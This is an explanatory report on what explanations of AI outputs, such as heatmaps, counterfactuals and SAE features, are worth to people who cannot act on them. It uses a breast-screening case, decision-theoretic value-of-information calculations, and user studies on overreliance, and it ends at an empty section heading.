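# The value of AI model explanations to people who cannot act on them

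## Model explanations and the people who receive them

An explanation of an AI model's output is information about how or why the model produced it. Researchers have built many tools to generate explanations because most modern models are black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Advocates of explanations usually argue that they help people make decisions. A loan officer who knows why a model rated an applicant as risky can overrule the rating, and an engineer who knows why a model fails can try to repair it. Many other people who receive an explanation have nothing to decide, such as a tenant whom a landlord has already refused or a customer whose price has already been set by the only insurer in town. User studies, decision theory and ethics all bear on what an explanation could be worth to them.

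### A screening case

A woman of fifty-six has a routine mammogram, and the radiologists see no sign of cancer. A model then scores the image for the chance that the mammogram missed a tumour or that one will soon appear, and her score is in the top seven per cent. Under the clinic's protocol, staff book an MRI scan for women who score above a cut-off, and the others return at the next routine round. Nobody at the clinic deliberates about her score, and neither does she, because she intends to keep the appointment. In its letter to her, the clinic offers an explanation of the score.

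The woman is invented, but the arrangement is close to that of ScreenTrustMRI, a Swedish randomised trial that Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. A model built by members of the team scored the mammograms of 59,354 women. Those with a clear mammogram and a score in the top 6.9% were eligible, and 34% of those invited accepted. A random draw then decided who had an MRI. Doctors found 36 cancers among the 559 women who had the scan, or 64 per thousand scans, nearly four times the yield of an earlier Dutch trial that had picked women by breast density. Some selection is unavoidable because, as Gudmundsson (2026) notes in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes more resources, so hospitals cannot offer it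 to everyone.

Other screening programmes also use a score to decide the next step. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes the MASAI trial in Malmö, in which one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England is starting a trial of AI-aided screening that will include nearly 700,000 women over three years. Many women may soon be able to ask why they got their score.

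### What the clinic could give her

The simplest answer would be for the clinic to tell the woman which part of the model raised her score. The model in the Swedish trial could allow this because it has separate components for underlying risk, the chance that tissue is masking a tumour, and suspicious signs. *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening*, which surveyed clinicians, proposed similarly plain options: a percentage risk with the main risk factors, an estimate of breast density, or an outline of suspicious masses on earlier mammograms. Many models are not divided into such clear components, and for those the clinic would need a technique designed to explain the model's output.

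The woman's explanation would probably start with a heatmap, which *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* lists among the common approaches for mammogram models. A heatmap is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Software makes one by hiding parts of the image and recording how the model's score changes, or by calculating how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of explainability research, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 70.6% had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions. They also note that a heatmap may correctly highlight a lesion the radiologist had already found but add nothing about risk factors, diagnosis or what to do next. The woman's radiologists found no lesion, so her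 heatmap may highlight tissue that looks ordinary to everyone.

A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have changed the output. For a loan applicant, that can be one sentence about income. For a woman whose mammogram gets a high score, it is a second, artificial image that looks like hers but gets a low score. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), any image that flips the result will do in principle, but the quality of the explanation depends on how close the new image is to the original. If the images differ in many ways, nobody can tell which differences mattered. The system in *Bilateral Asymmetry Guided Counterfactual Generating Network for Mammogram Classification* (2020) generates a "healthy version" of the features the network extracts from a breast with a lesion, removing the trace of the lesion while leaving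 the rest much the same. The woman would learn what her breast would have to look like to get a low score, but she has no way to make it look like that.

The clinic could instead show her past mammograms that the model represents in much the same way as hers, and tell her what happened to those patients. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) presents a way to find such cases. The software reduces each medical image to a "fingerprint" of the few internal features most active on it, then searches an archive for the nearest fingerprints. Five features were enough to keep 97.7% of the retrieval quality of the model's full representation. Past cases are probably the easiest kind of explanation for a patient to understand, but they don't show which of the shared features affected the score.

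Mechanistic interpretability studies those internal features to try to work out the computations inside a neural network. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a network's internal activity into many features that researchers then try to label. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained one on a model that had learned from mammograms paired with radiology reports. The SAE takes the 2,048 numbers the model uses to represent a patch of the image, converts them into 16,384 features, and rebuilds the original numbers from those features. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and the total activity of the features, so only a few features respond to any one patch.

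Nakka then looked at the ten features most associated with suspicious calcifications, small deposits of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. In the example heatmaps, seven of the ten were strongly active inside the area that annotators had marked. But the localisation scores were low. On a scale that runs to 1, the best of the ten reached 0.278 and three fell below 0.01. Another feature tracked irrelevant background and stayed active whether or not there were calcifications. *Mammo-FM* (2025) comes closer to something a patient could read. It ranks SAE features by how much they contribute to a breast cancer risk score, then links them to text. The ranking uses Shapley values, a rule for dividing credit for a result among its contributors.

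If the model is a language model that accepts images, the clinic can also ask it why the score is high. It will write a fluent paragraph, which takes almost no effort to get and is easier to read than a heatmap. But the model generates this paragraph word by word, like any other text, and nothing in the procedure ensures that the paragraph reflects the computation behind the score. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that explanations from generative models can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did.

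### Faithfulness

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model did. An unfaithful explanation still counts as an explanation here, because the woman receives it, reads it, perhaps feels better for it, and can rarely tell that it is unfaithful.

Researchers can sometimes check whether an explanation is right by interfering with the model. If the explanation identifies the right component, changing that component should change the output in the predicted way and leave unrelated behaviour alone. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes this as the test for claims about a network's internals. Nakka ran a similar test on the mammogram model. With as few as ten features left on, the model often classified nearly as well as before, and when Nakka switched off more than ten of the top features, its accuracy dropped sharply. This is fair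 evidence that the model depends on those features, but it does not establish that the labels people attach to them are right.

Faithfulness is harder to judge for heatmaps because the various tests for it measure different things, and one method can pass some and fail others. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of respondents had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it.

A faithful explanation describes the model, not the patient's body. If the score relied on irrelevant background, a faithful explanation would reveal that flaw in the model without telling the woman anything new about her breast. A faithful explanation also isn't necessarily useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual that is true to the model but would require the person to be a different age. They also concede, importantly for patients, that someone who only wants to know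 whether to rely on an output may not need a faithful explanation.

### Who receives an explanation

| Recipient | In the screening case | What the recipient can do with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The team that built the scoring model | Trace errors, change the training data, retrain the model |
| Clinician or other operator | The radiologist who runs the model and passes on the score | Look at the image again, query the score, depart from the protocol if the clinic allows it |
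| Auditor | A regulator or a hospital's own reviewers | Check the tool against the rules, demand changes |
| Affected person | The woman | Decline the scan, ask for another reading, complain, or nothing |
| Onlooker | Her sister, a journalist, a patient whose old mammogram helped to train the model | Ask questions in public, ask for the removal of personal data, or nothing |

The table adapts a scheme from *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), in which Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argued that you can't say whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They separate the operator, who works directly with the model, from the "executor", who makes the decision. They could not agree among themselves on who the executor is in medicine, where the doctor chooses treatments with the model's advice and is responsible for them, but the patient makes the final decision.

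But under a fixed protocol, whoever set the cut-off made most of the decision before the woman arrived. Tomsett and colleagues noticed the same thing about loans, where senior staff settle the logic and the employee at the counter passes on the result. The woman's radiologist may be in much the same position. An explanation that the patient cannot use may therefore not be useful to the clinician either.

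Onlookers can do even less. A patient whose old mammogram went into a neural network's training data may be able to have the image deleted, but the network will keep giving the same scores until someone retrains it.

Orgad and colleagues also list audiences, each with something to do: developers curate data, clinicians validate the model's reasoning, end users trust or override the output, and auditors enforce compliance. The list omits people who are affected by the output but cannot act on it.

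### Four ways of being unable to act

Whether people can act on an explanation depends partly on what counts as acting. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about what they would do with information from an AI system. The researchers counted 2,190 mental "actions", such as trusting the system more or understanding its output, compared with 270 acts in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system itself. One doctor who expected to trust the tool more acknowledged that this was "not an active verb."

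It is clearer to use "act" only for choices that make an outward difference, and to count understanding, trust and relief as separate goods. If a change of mind were also an act, hardly anyone would ever be unable to act, and the problem this report addresses would disappear by definition. Actionability is the extent to which an explanation leads someone to a useful action they would not otherwise have taken. A user without a decision is a person who receives a model's output or is affected by it but, for any of several reasons, has no choice that an explanation could change.

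Sometimes the person who receives an explanation has no options. In the Swedish trial, 652 women with very high scores agreed to take part and were then randomly assigned to the group without MRI. Within the trial, no explanation of the score, however faithful, could have got them a scan. The customer of the only insurer in town has no alternative either.

The woman with the appointment can stay at home, as 104 of the 663 women whom the trial assigned to MRI did. But she is going whatever the heatmap looks like, so the explanation would not change her choice. Whether an explanation changes a choice depends on the woman as much as on the explanation. A woman who dreads the scanner might go if the model had reacted to a suspicious spot and stay away if it had reacted only to dense tissue, so the same heatmap would be worth having for her. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and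 Hullman, 2025) calculates the value of an explanation from the improvement it makes possible in a specified decision.

Someone else may be able to act on the explanation. If the heatmap is warmest over the scar of an old operation, the woman cannot correct the score, but she knows about the scar, and a radiologist can go back to the image. Salim and colleagues raise the possibility that radiologists should re-read the mammograms of all women with very high scores. A heatmap could show them where to look, and would do so just as well if the clinic sent it to them directly and the woman never saw it.

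People who cannot act on an explanation when they receive it may be able to act on it later. About 30% of cancers in screened women are found between screenings. If a woman sent home under the protocol were later diagnosed this way, an explanation in her file might support a complaint or help her doctors find out what went wrong. The refused tenant will apply for another flat, and the reasons for the first refusal are useful to the extent that the next landlord's model works like the last one's.

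An argument that holds for one of these people can fail for another. Explaining a score to the women who were randomly assigned to the group without MRI may well be pointless, while explaining a refusal to the tenant may still be worthwhile. We therefore need to consider what an explanation gives the person in each situation, whether by enabling some action after all or in some other way.

Instead of explaining the woman's score, a clinic could offer her evidence that acting on such scores helps. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium for years on evidence that they worked, without knowing how. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports the main result of the Swedish trial: among women with clear mammograms and high scores, those who had the extra MRI had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. This result supports acting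 on a high score but does not explain why any one woman received hers. Whether such evidence would serve her as well as an explanation, or better, remains an open question.

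## How a decision gives an explanation its value

To compare an explanation with trial evidence, or with no explanation, we need a measure of its worth. In the framework that Guo and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, an explanation is a piece of information, like a blood test or a weather forecast. Its worth is how much better someone can expect to do by choosing after seeing it instead of before. For a person with only one option, that worth is always zero. The proof is short, but a patient or a tenant might reasonably reject its assumptions.

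### The value of information

The framework starts with the possible states of the world, such as a patient having or not having a disease, and a probability for each. Someone has to choose an action without knowing the state. A utility function, $u(a,s)$, gives the score for taking action $a$ when the state is $s$. Before choosing, the person may receive a signal, $v$, such as a test result, a model's prediction or an explanation of that prediction.

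Without a signal, the best expected score is

$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_s$ means the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities, and $\max_a$ means taking whichever action makes that average highest. With a signal, the best expected score is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}_s[u(a,s) \mid v]\right]$$

The inner average now uses the probabilities as revised after seeing $v$, and the outer average runs over all the signals that might arrive. The value of information is the difference:

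$$\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$$

The two scores differ only in whether the choice comes before or after the signal. Both describe an ideal reasoner, who knows the true probabilities, revises them correctly and always picks the best action. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that choosing after the signal never gives such a reasoner a lower score than choosing before it, since the signal at worst leaves the choice unchanged.

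### A biopsy

One of the decisions Guo and colleagues analyse is whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Leaving the patient alone has a fixed score between 0 and 1, whether or not the patient has the disease. Suppose that score is 0.5 and the chance of disease is 0.3. A biopsy then has an expected score of 0.3, so the doctor does better to leave the patient alone.

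Now suppose the doctor can first run a test. A positive result has probability 0.4 and raises the chance of disease to 0.6. A negative result has probability 0.6 and lowers the chance to 0.1. The doctor does the biopsy after a positive result, for an expected score of 0.6, and leaves the patient alone after a negative result, for an expected score of 0.5. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54 with the test and 0.50 without it, so the test is worth 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04.

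A less accurate test moves the chance of disease to 0.45 or 0.2, with the same probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. A biopsy is the better choice only when the chance is above 0.5, so the doctor leaves the patient alone after either result. The test is therefore worth 0, even though the doctor knows more about the patient after it.

If the hospital permits only one action, every test is worth 0, even one that reveals the disease with certainty, because no result can change the action and the revised chances average to the original one. For instance, if biopsies were compulsory, the expected score with the sharp test would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as without the test.

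The woman who will keep her MRI appointment whatever the heatmap looks like is like the doctor with the blurry test, and the women whom the Swedish trial assigned to no MRI are like the doctor with one permitted action.

A test's value also depends on the scores. In another version of the biopsy problem, Guo and colleagues score an unnecessary biopsy at −100, going without a biopsy at −10, and a biopsy that finds disease at 0. A biopsy is then worth doing only if the chance of disease is above 0.9, so even the sharp test would be worth nothing.

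A patient with no choice today may face the original biopsy decision later, with probability 0.25. The sharp test is then worth 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01 to her now, assuming the result is still as informative when she decides. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) treat uncertain choices the same way, weighting each decision a listener might face by its probability and adding up the results.

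Adding a separate decision like this can never make information less valuable. De Lara proves that it is also the only change that makes every possible signal at least as valuable as before. Adding another option to the same decision can make information less valuable. Suppose the hospital buys a scanner that scores 0.9 for every patient, ill or well. The doctor will always use the scanner, and the value of the sharp test falls from 0.04 to 0, although patients are much better off. So people with more options don't always have more use for explanations.

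### When the reader already has the input

The framework leads to an awkward result for most of the tools that the previous section described. Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 is that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both:

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

Here $X$ is the input, such as the mammogram, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's prediction and $Z$ is the explanation.

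The proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s about garbling, which means passing a signal through a process that may lose or scramble information but cannot add any. The blurry biopsy test is a garbling of the sharp one. If a careless clerk recorded 30% of the sharp test's positive results as negative and 20% of its negative results as positive, a recorded positive would mean a 0.45 chance of disease and a recorded negative a 0.2 chance, exactly as with the blurry test.

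*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three conditions that Blackwell showed to be equivalent. The first is that one signal is a garbling of another. The second is that every strategy achievable with the garbled signal is also achievable with the original. The third is that every ideal reasoner, with any prior beliefs and any scores, does at least as well with the original. So we can know that the sharp test is at least as good as the blurry one for every decision without checking each decision separately.

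Proposition 1 then follows from comparing two bundles of information. The smaller contains the mammogram and the score, and the larger adds the heatmap. Anyone with the larger bundle can produce the smaller one by discarding the heatmap, and anyone with the smaller bundle can produce the larger one by running the heatmap software. Each bundle is therefore a garbling of the other, so neither can be worth more. Some explanation software makes random choices as it runs, but this does not make the larger bundle worth more, because random noise unrelated to the patient carries no information about her.

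The prediction is redundant for the same reason, since the model computed it from the image. An ideal reasoner with the mammogram wouldn't need the model. This is obviously wrong as a description of radiologists, because they aren't ideal reasoners.

### Why explanations can still help people

The screened woman cannot read a mammogram, so the input is of no use to her. Suppose she has to decide about the biopsy herself, and knows only that her score is high and that 30% of women with such scores have the disease. Suppose also that a high score can come from calcifications, in which case the chance of disease is 60%, or from dense tissue, in which case it is 10%. If 40% of high scores come from calcifications, a faithful explanation of which one produced her score would be worth 0.04 to her. It would be worth nothing to an ideal reader of the image, who could already work out the cause.

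But she would need to know what calcifications imply. Guo and colleagues point out that people who don't already have some idea of how features relate to outcomes can't judge an explanation, and benefit only if it gives them the probability directly. Chen, Feng and colleagues use causal diagrams to reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022). They show that explanations derived from a model can improve people's understanding of how the model behaves, but not of the right answer or of when the model is wrong, unless people bring some knowledge of the task, such as where the prostate is and what a dark patch on the scan suggests.

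Radiologists do see the image, but an explanation can still save them work that an ideal reasoner would do instantly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show that computation can create information that an observer with limited computing power can use, even though in classical information theory processing data cannot increase the information they carry about something else. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes the same point about observers with limited time. For example, a number already determines its prime factors, but being told them can help someone who cannot factorise it instantly. An ideal reasoner also knows exactly how images relate to cancer, whereas a radiologist may learn something about this from a model trained on more mammograms than anyone could read.

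People also make poor choices with good information, and an explanation may reduce their mistakes or add to them. Harding and colleagues imagine a man, Bob, who has a thatched roof and whose neighbour's thatched house has burned down in a drought. Such fires need both thatch and drought, but Bob doesn't know this. He considers it equally likely that they need only thatch, only drought, both together, or either one. Keeping his roof scores −1 if thatch is a cause and +1 if it isn't, and replacing it scores 0.

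An ideal Bob would replace the roof without asking anyone, since keeping it has an expected score of −0.5. But Harding and colleagues also consider a Bob who only tends towards the better choice. If a friend tells him that the house burned because of the thatch, the expected score for keeping his roof falls to −1 and he becomes more likely to replace it. If she says it burned because of the drought, which is equally true and rules out as many possibilities, the expected score rises to −1/3. Taking her words literally, he becomes less likely to replace the roof than if she had said nothing.

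### Three measures

Because the ideal reasoner gains nothing from the explanation, Guo and colleagues ask how much an explanation could help a person extract from the input. Their theoretic value of explanation is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the ideal reasoner's gain from having the input. In a house-pricing example, the input is the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. Knowing these reduces the ideal reasoner's average pricing error by 24.2 percentage points. If the reduction were close to zero, testing explanations on that task would have little point.

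The human-complementary value is how much the ideal reasoner gains from the input when it already knows a person's judgement. For house prices this was 9 points, so the human estimates already contained much of the useful information in the three facts.

An experiment measures the behavioural value, which is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. It can be negative. A doctor who overreacts to the blurry test, and does a biopsy whenever the chance of disease reaches 0.45, has an expected score of 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.48. That is 0.02 lower than the score of a doctor who ignores the test.

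The behavioural value can also exceed the theoretic value. A doctor who does a biopsy on everyone scores 0.3. If an explanation of the blurry result persuades her to stop, her score rises by 0.2, although an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from it. So an explanation with a theoretic value of zero can still benefit people who have a choice and are making it badly. Guo and colleagues apply the three measures to earlier user studies to see whether the explanations failed or the tasks left them little room to help.

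If only one action is possible, all three measures are zero. The behavioural value is zero even for people who reason very badly, because they do the same thing with or without the explanation. This result is stronger than Proposition 1 because it applies to any explanation, however it was made, and to people who have never seen the input.

### When the unknown is the model

Proposition 1 depends on treating the model as fixed. A heatmap depends on the image, the score and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. If the question is whether a patient has cancer, the weights are the same for every patient, so the image and the score determine the heatmap. The image and the score may not determine the heatmap if the question is about the model itself.

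Suppose a hospital uses one of two models to read breast scans. One responds to breast tissue, and the other responds to a label that the scanner prints on the image. Both give a particular image the same high score. A reviewer who considers the two models equally likely has to say which one the hospital is using, and gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only the image and the model's score, the reviewer has to guess and would average 0.5 points. A faithful heatmap would show which model it was and raise the average to 1. The explanation is therefore worth 0.5 points, even to an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction.

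The proof fails because the reviewer can't run the heatmap software without knowing which model to run it on. If the reviewer also had the weights, the explanation would again be redundant for an ideal reasoner, but hardly for a human faced with millions of numbers.

Guo and colleagues apply the framework to an audit in which the unknown is whether a language model trained on toxic comments. Hullman uses the same example in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, and argues that the best achievable score depends on the task, not on the explanation method. That is right when the unknown is a fact about the patient and the reasoner has the input, but not in general for an auditor who sees one prompt, one output and an explanation, because the explanation may reveal something about the model that the prompt and output do not.

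Chen and colleagues suggest that patients care more about whether a model's diagnosis is correct, while defendants and loan applicants may care about how the model decides, and especially about its mistakes. An explanation could therefore inform a refused tenant even if she had a complete copy of her file. But it would have no decision value for her unless she had, now or later, a choice that depended on how the model works.

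### From actions to beliefs

Perhaps an explanation is valuable because it gives people more accurate beliefs, whether or not they act on them. The framework does cover beliefs. Every decision problem has an equivalent version in which the action is to state a probability, and Hullman recommends using it to find out whether people fail to learn from an explanation or learn from it and then choose badly. The score for stating probability $p$ when the state turns out to be $s$ is

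$$\hat{u}(p,s) = u(a^*(p),s)$$

where $a^*(p)$ is the action that would be best if $p$ were correct. In effect, someone acts on the stated belief and awards the resulting score. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that nobody can expect to do better by stating a probability they don't hold.

In the biopsy problem, stating any probability of at least 0.5 scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Stating anything lower scores 0.5. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.45 earn the same, because both lead to leaving the patient alone. If the only permitted action is $a_0$, the best action is $a_0$ whatever the belief, and the rule becomes

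$$\hat{u}(p,s) = u(a_0,s)$$

The stated probability no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the score doesn't depend on what the patient believes, though it may still be lower if she is ill. Whether she is healthy or ill, she gets the same score for being certain that she is healthy as for being certain that she isn't. Scoring a user's beliefs instead of her actions therefore gives her no credit for believing the truth if she has no decision to make.

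She gets credit only if we value accuracy for itself and add it to the score. One standard way is to add $1-(p-s)^2$, where $s$ is 1 if she has the disease and 0 if she does not. Before any test, an honest belief of 0.3 has an expected score of 0.79. The sharp test raises this to 0.85 and the blurry test to 0.805, so for a patient who can do nothing, the sharp test now has a value of 0.06 and the blurry test 0.015. But all of that value comes from the added accuracy score, and nothing in the biopsy problem determines how much weight accuracy should have against her health.

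Harding and colleagues stress that the decisions in their account can be very abstract. One is a game in which the listener imagines other ways things might have gone, picks a factor to change, and wins a point whenever changing it would alter the outcome. A patient could do well at this game even if she could change nothing in her own life. The game seems a reasonable measure of how well she understands causes, but playing it well benefits her only if that understanding is worth something to her, as information is to people who want it for its own sake.

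### What the result assumes

The result for people with one option holds only if the list of options is complete. A woman who cannot get an MRI might still warn her sister, ask for another reading of the mammogram or put off a long trip. An explanation that affected any of these choices could have value. The calculations above also include only one person's choices. If a radiologist or a regulator could use the woman's explanation, its value would be counted in their decision problems, not hers, even if she were the one who benefited.

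The utility function also has to include everything the person cares about. A reader commenting on *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, imagined an AI counsellor advising a college student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. The explanation is that the department mistreats women, and some students might enrol out of indignation. Judged by later regret, the explanation would have made their choices worse, but the students might not accept regret as the right test. Guo and colleagues concede that their approach works poorly for some decisions, including highly individual ones and those for which past data are a poor guide.

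Finally, the utility function depends only on the action and the state, so it leaves out whether the woman sleeps better or lies awake because of her explanation. If we let utility depend on the signal as well, an explanation could help or harm someone who had only one option, but we would need experiments with people to find out how much.

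## Whether explanations improve the choices of people who can act

Experiments before 2025 usually found only a small difference in how often people got the answer right with and without an explanation. Where the difference was large, much of it seems to have come from persuasion and not from anything people learned. People with a decision to make ought to be the easiest to help, because they can use an explanation to accept good advice and reject bad advice.

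### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. Of the 5,126 papers the initial search found, 74 qualified. They reported 106 experiments, many with several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes. Guo and colleagues later described this as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes.

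Each effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Explanations made no visible difference. Participants saw an explanation of the AI's output in 142 of the 370 comparisons, and their average gain over people working alone was 0.62. In the other 228, they saw no explanation, and the average gain was 0.65. Both gains include the benefit of the AI's advice, so only the difference between them is evidence about explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to other questions, such as how to divide a task between a person and a machine.

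That advice goes a little further than the evidence. The two groups of experiments had different tasks, models and participants, and researchers may have added explanations mainly where people were struggling. The margins of error are also wide enough to include a small effect in either direction. A better test is to randomly assign people to do the same task with or without an explanation.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were also of an older kind that sorts things into categories or predicts numbers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover experiments with generative AI. They used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results, and by October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help outperformed people alone (effect size 0.53), and the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

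This result is more encouraging for explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have had other advantages. Two older experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed help show what might produce such an average.

### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers had written the fakes. A simple model got 87% of the test reviews right. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

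Some participants saw a heatmap that highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model, using darker shades for words with more weight. Others saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review and the model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The same, with two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The same, with a heatmap in place of the similar reviews | 72.5% |
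| The verdict and a statement that the model was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Guo and colleagues estimated the behavioural value of the heatmap at 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), meaning ten more correct answers per hundred than with the verdict alone. The similar reviews had a value of 0.08. A heatmap that highlighted ten words at random had a value of 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10).

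A random heatmap is a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but carries no information. It helped because people who saw it accepted the model's verdict more often, and the verdict was usually right. It cannot have helped anyone tell a fake review from a genuine one, or a right verdict from a wrong one. Most of the real heatmap's benefit may also have come from people accepting the verdict more often.

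A rough calculation supports this. People who saw the real heatmap followed the model on 78.7% of reviews. If they had chosen at random which verdicts to follow, they would have been right on 0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 71.2% of reviews. They were right on 72.5%, so their own judgement and the content of the heatmap together added about one percentage point.

The real heatmap had some effect of its own, because people followed the model 78.7% of the time with it and 73.4% of the time with the random one. But Lai and Tan found no statistically significant difference between how often people with the real heatmap accepted correct verdicts and how often they accepted incorrect ones, so this result doesn't show that the heatmap helped them judge when to follow the model.

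One sentence about the model's accuracy did at least as well as any of the explanations. It showed people that they would do better to follow the model almost every time, which they needed to know and couldn't learn from the heatmap. But test results can also persuade people merely by sounding like evidence. When Lai and Tan falsely told other participants that the model was 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, those participants still followed it more than people who were told nothing about its accuracy. Adding that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times" made the effect too small to detect.

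### Beer, books and law school questions

In the hotel experiment, the model was far better than the people. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the same was true of earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, and that in each of them the AI would have done even better alone. They wanted to know whether explanations help when people and AI are about equally good, so that each can correct the other's mistakes.

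The study had three tasks and 1,626 participants. In two of the tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In pilot tests, people judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews correctly, and the researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was 84% accurate. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlighted words that supported the recommendation, or highlighted words for both sides. In a fourth condition, people saw words for both sides only when the AI was unsure, and in one version a researcher picked the phrases by hand.

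On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted words to explain its recommendation. Guo and colleagues calculated eight behavioural values for the beer and book reviews, all between −0.02 and 0.01.

The explanations added little because people could already do the task. Anyone who reads a beer review sees the words that the AI highlights and knows that "disgusting" is a bad sign. Guo and colleagues measured how much information the explanations could add, for an ideal reasoner, to people's own judgements, and found that nearly all of them could add almost nothing. For the hotel reviews, by contrast, people's unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the available information. A pilot without explanations would have shown this difference before the full experiment.

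People with AI help still got about 11% of the beer reviews wrong. Better advice about when to overrule the AI would have reduced those errors, but highlighted words didn't provide it.

The third task was much harder. It used 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the American law school admission test. In a pilot, people got 67% of them right, and the AI got 65%. The explanations were short written arguments, which the researchers condensed from the book for the right answers and wrote in a similar style for the wrong ones, so that there was an argument for any answer the AI chose. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised people's scores by about a fifth over working alone. Adding the arguments produced no significant further gain, even though people had plenty of room to improve.

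These arguments resemble what a language model produces when someone asks it to justify an answer. They were fluent and relevant, and they supported wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Following wrong advice

Overreliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong. For the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

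The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. People working alone could easily spot most of those mistakes, so participants may have learned to be suspicious.

Overreliance can explain why the same kind of explanation helped with hotel reviews but not with beer reviews. When a person and an AI disagree about which of two answers is correct, one of them is right. If the person always switched to the AI's answer, her accuracy would change by the difference between the AI's accuracy and her own. If an explanation makes her switch in a quarter of disagreements, regardless of who is right, her accuracy changes by a quarter of that difference. The difference was about 36 percentage points for the hotel reviews, so the explanation would raise her accuracy by about nine points. For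 the beer reviews, it would change her accuracy by less than one point. The measured effects were close to these predictions.

So an explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI will look useful whenever the AI is better than they are. This may partly explain the newer result on generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance most where the AI was stronger than they were. In such tasks, anything that makes people follow the AI more should raise their scores.

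But a generative model can also include useful facts in its explanation, such as a quotation from a document or a step in a calculation, which may help people catch the model's errors. Researchers can distinguish persuasion from useful facts by looking at cases where the AI is wrong, because persuasion makes people do worse on those cases and useful facts should make them do better. Average performance over all cases could improve for either reason.

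### Explanations that people can check

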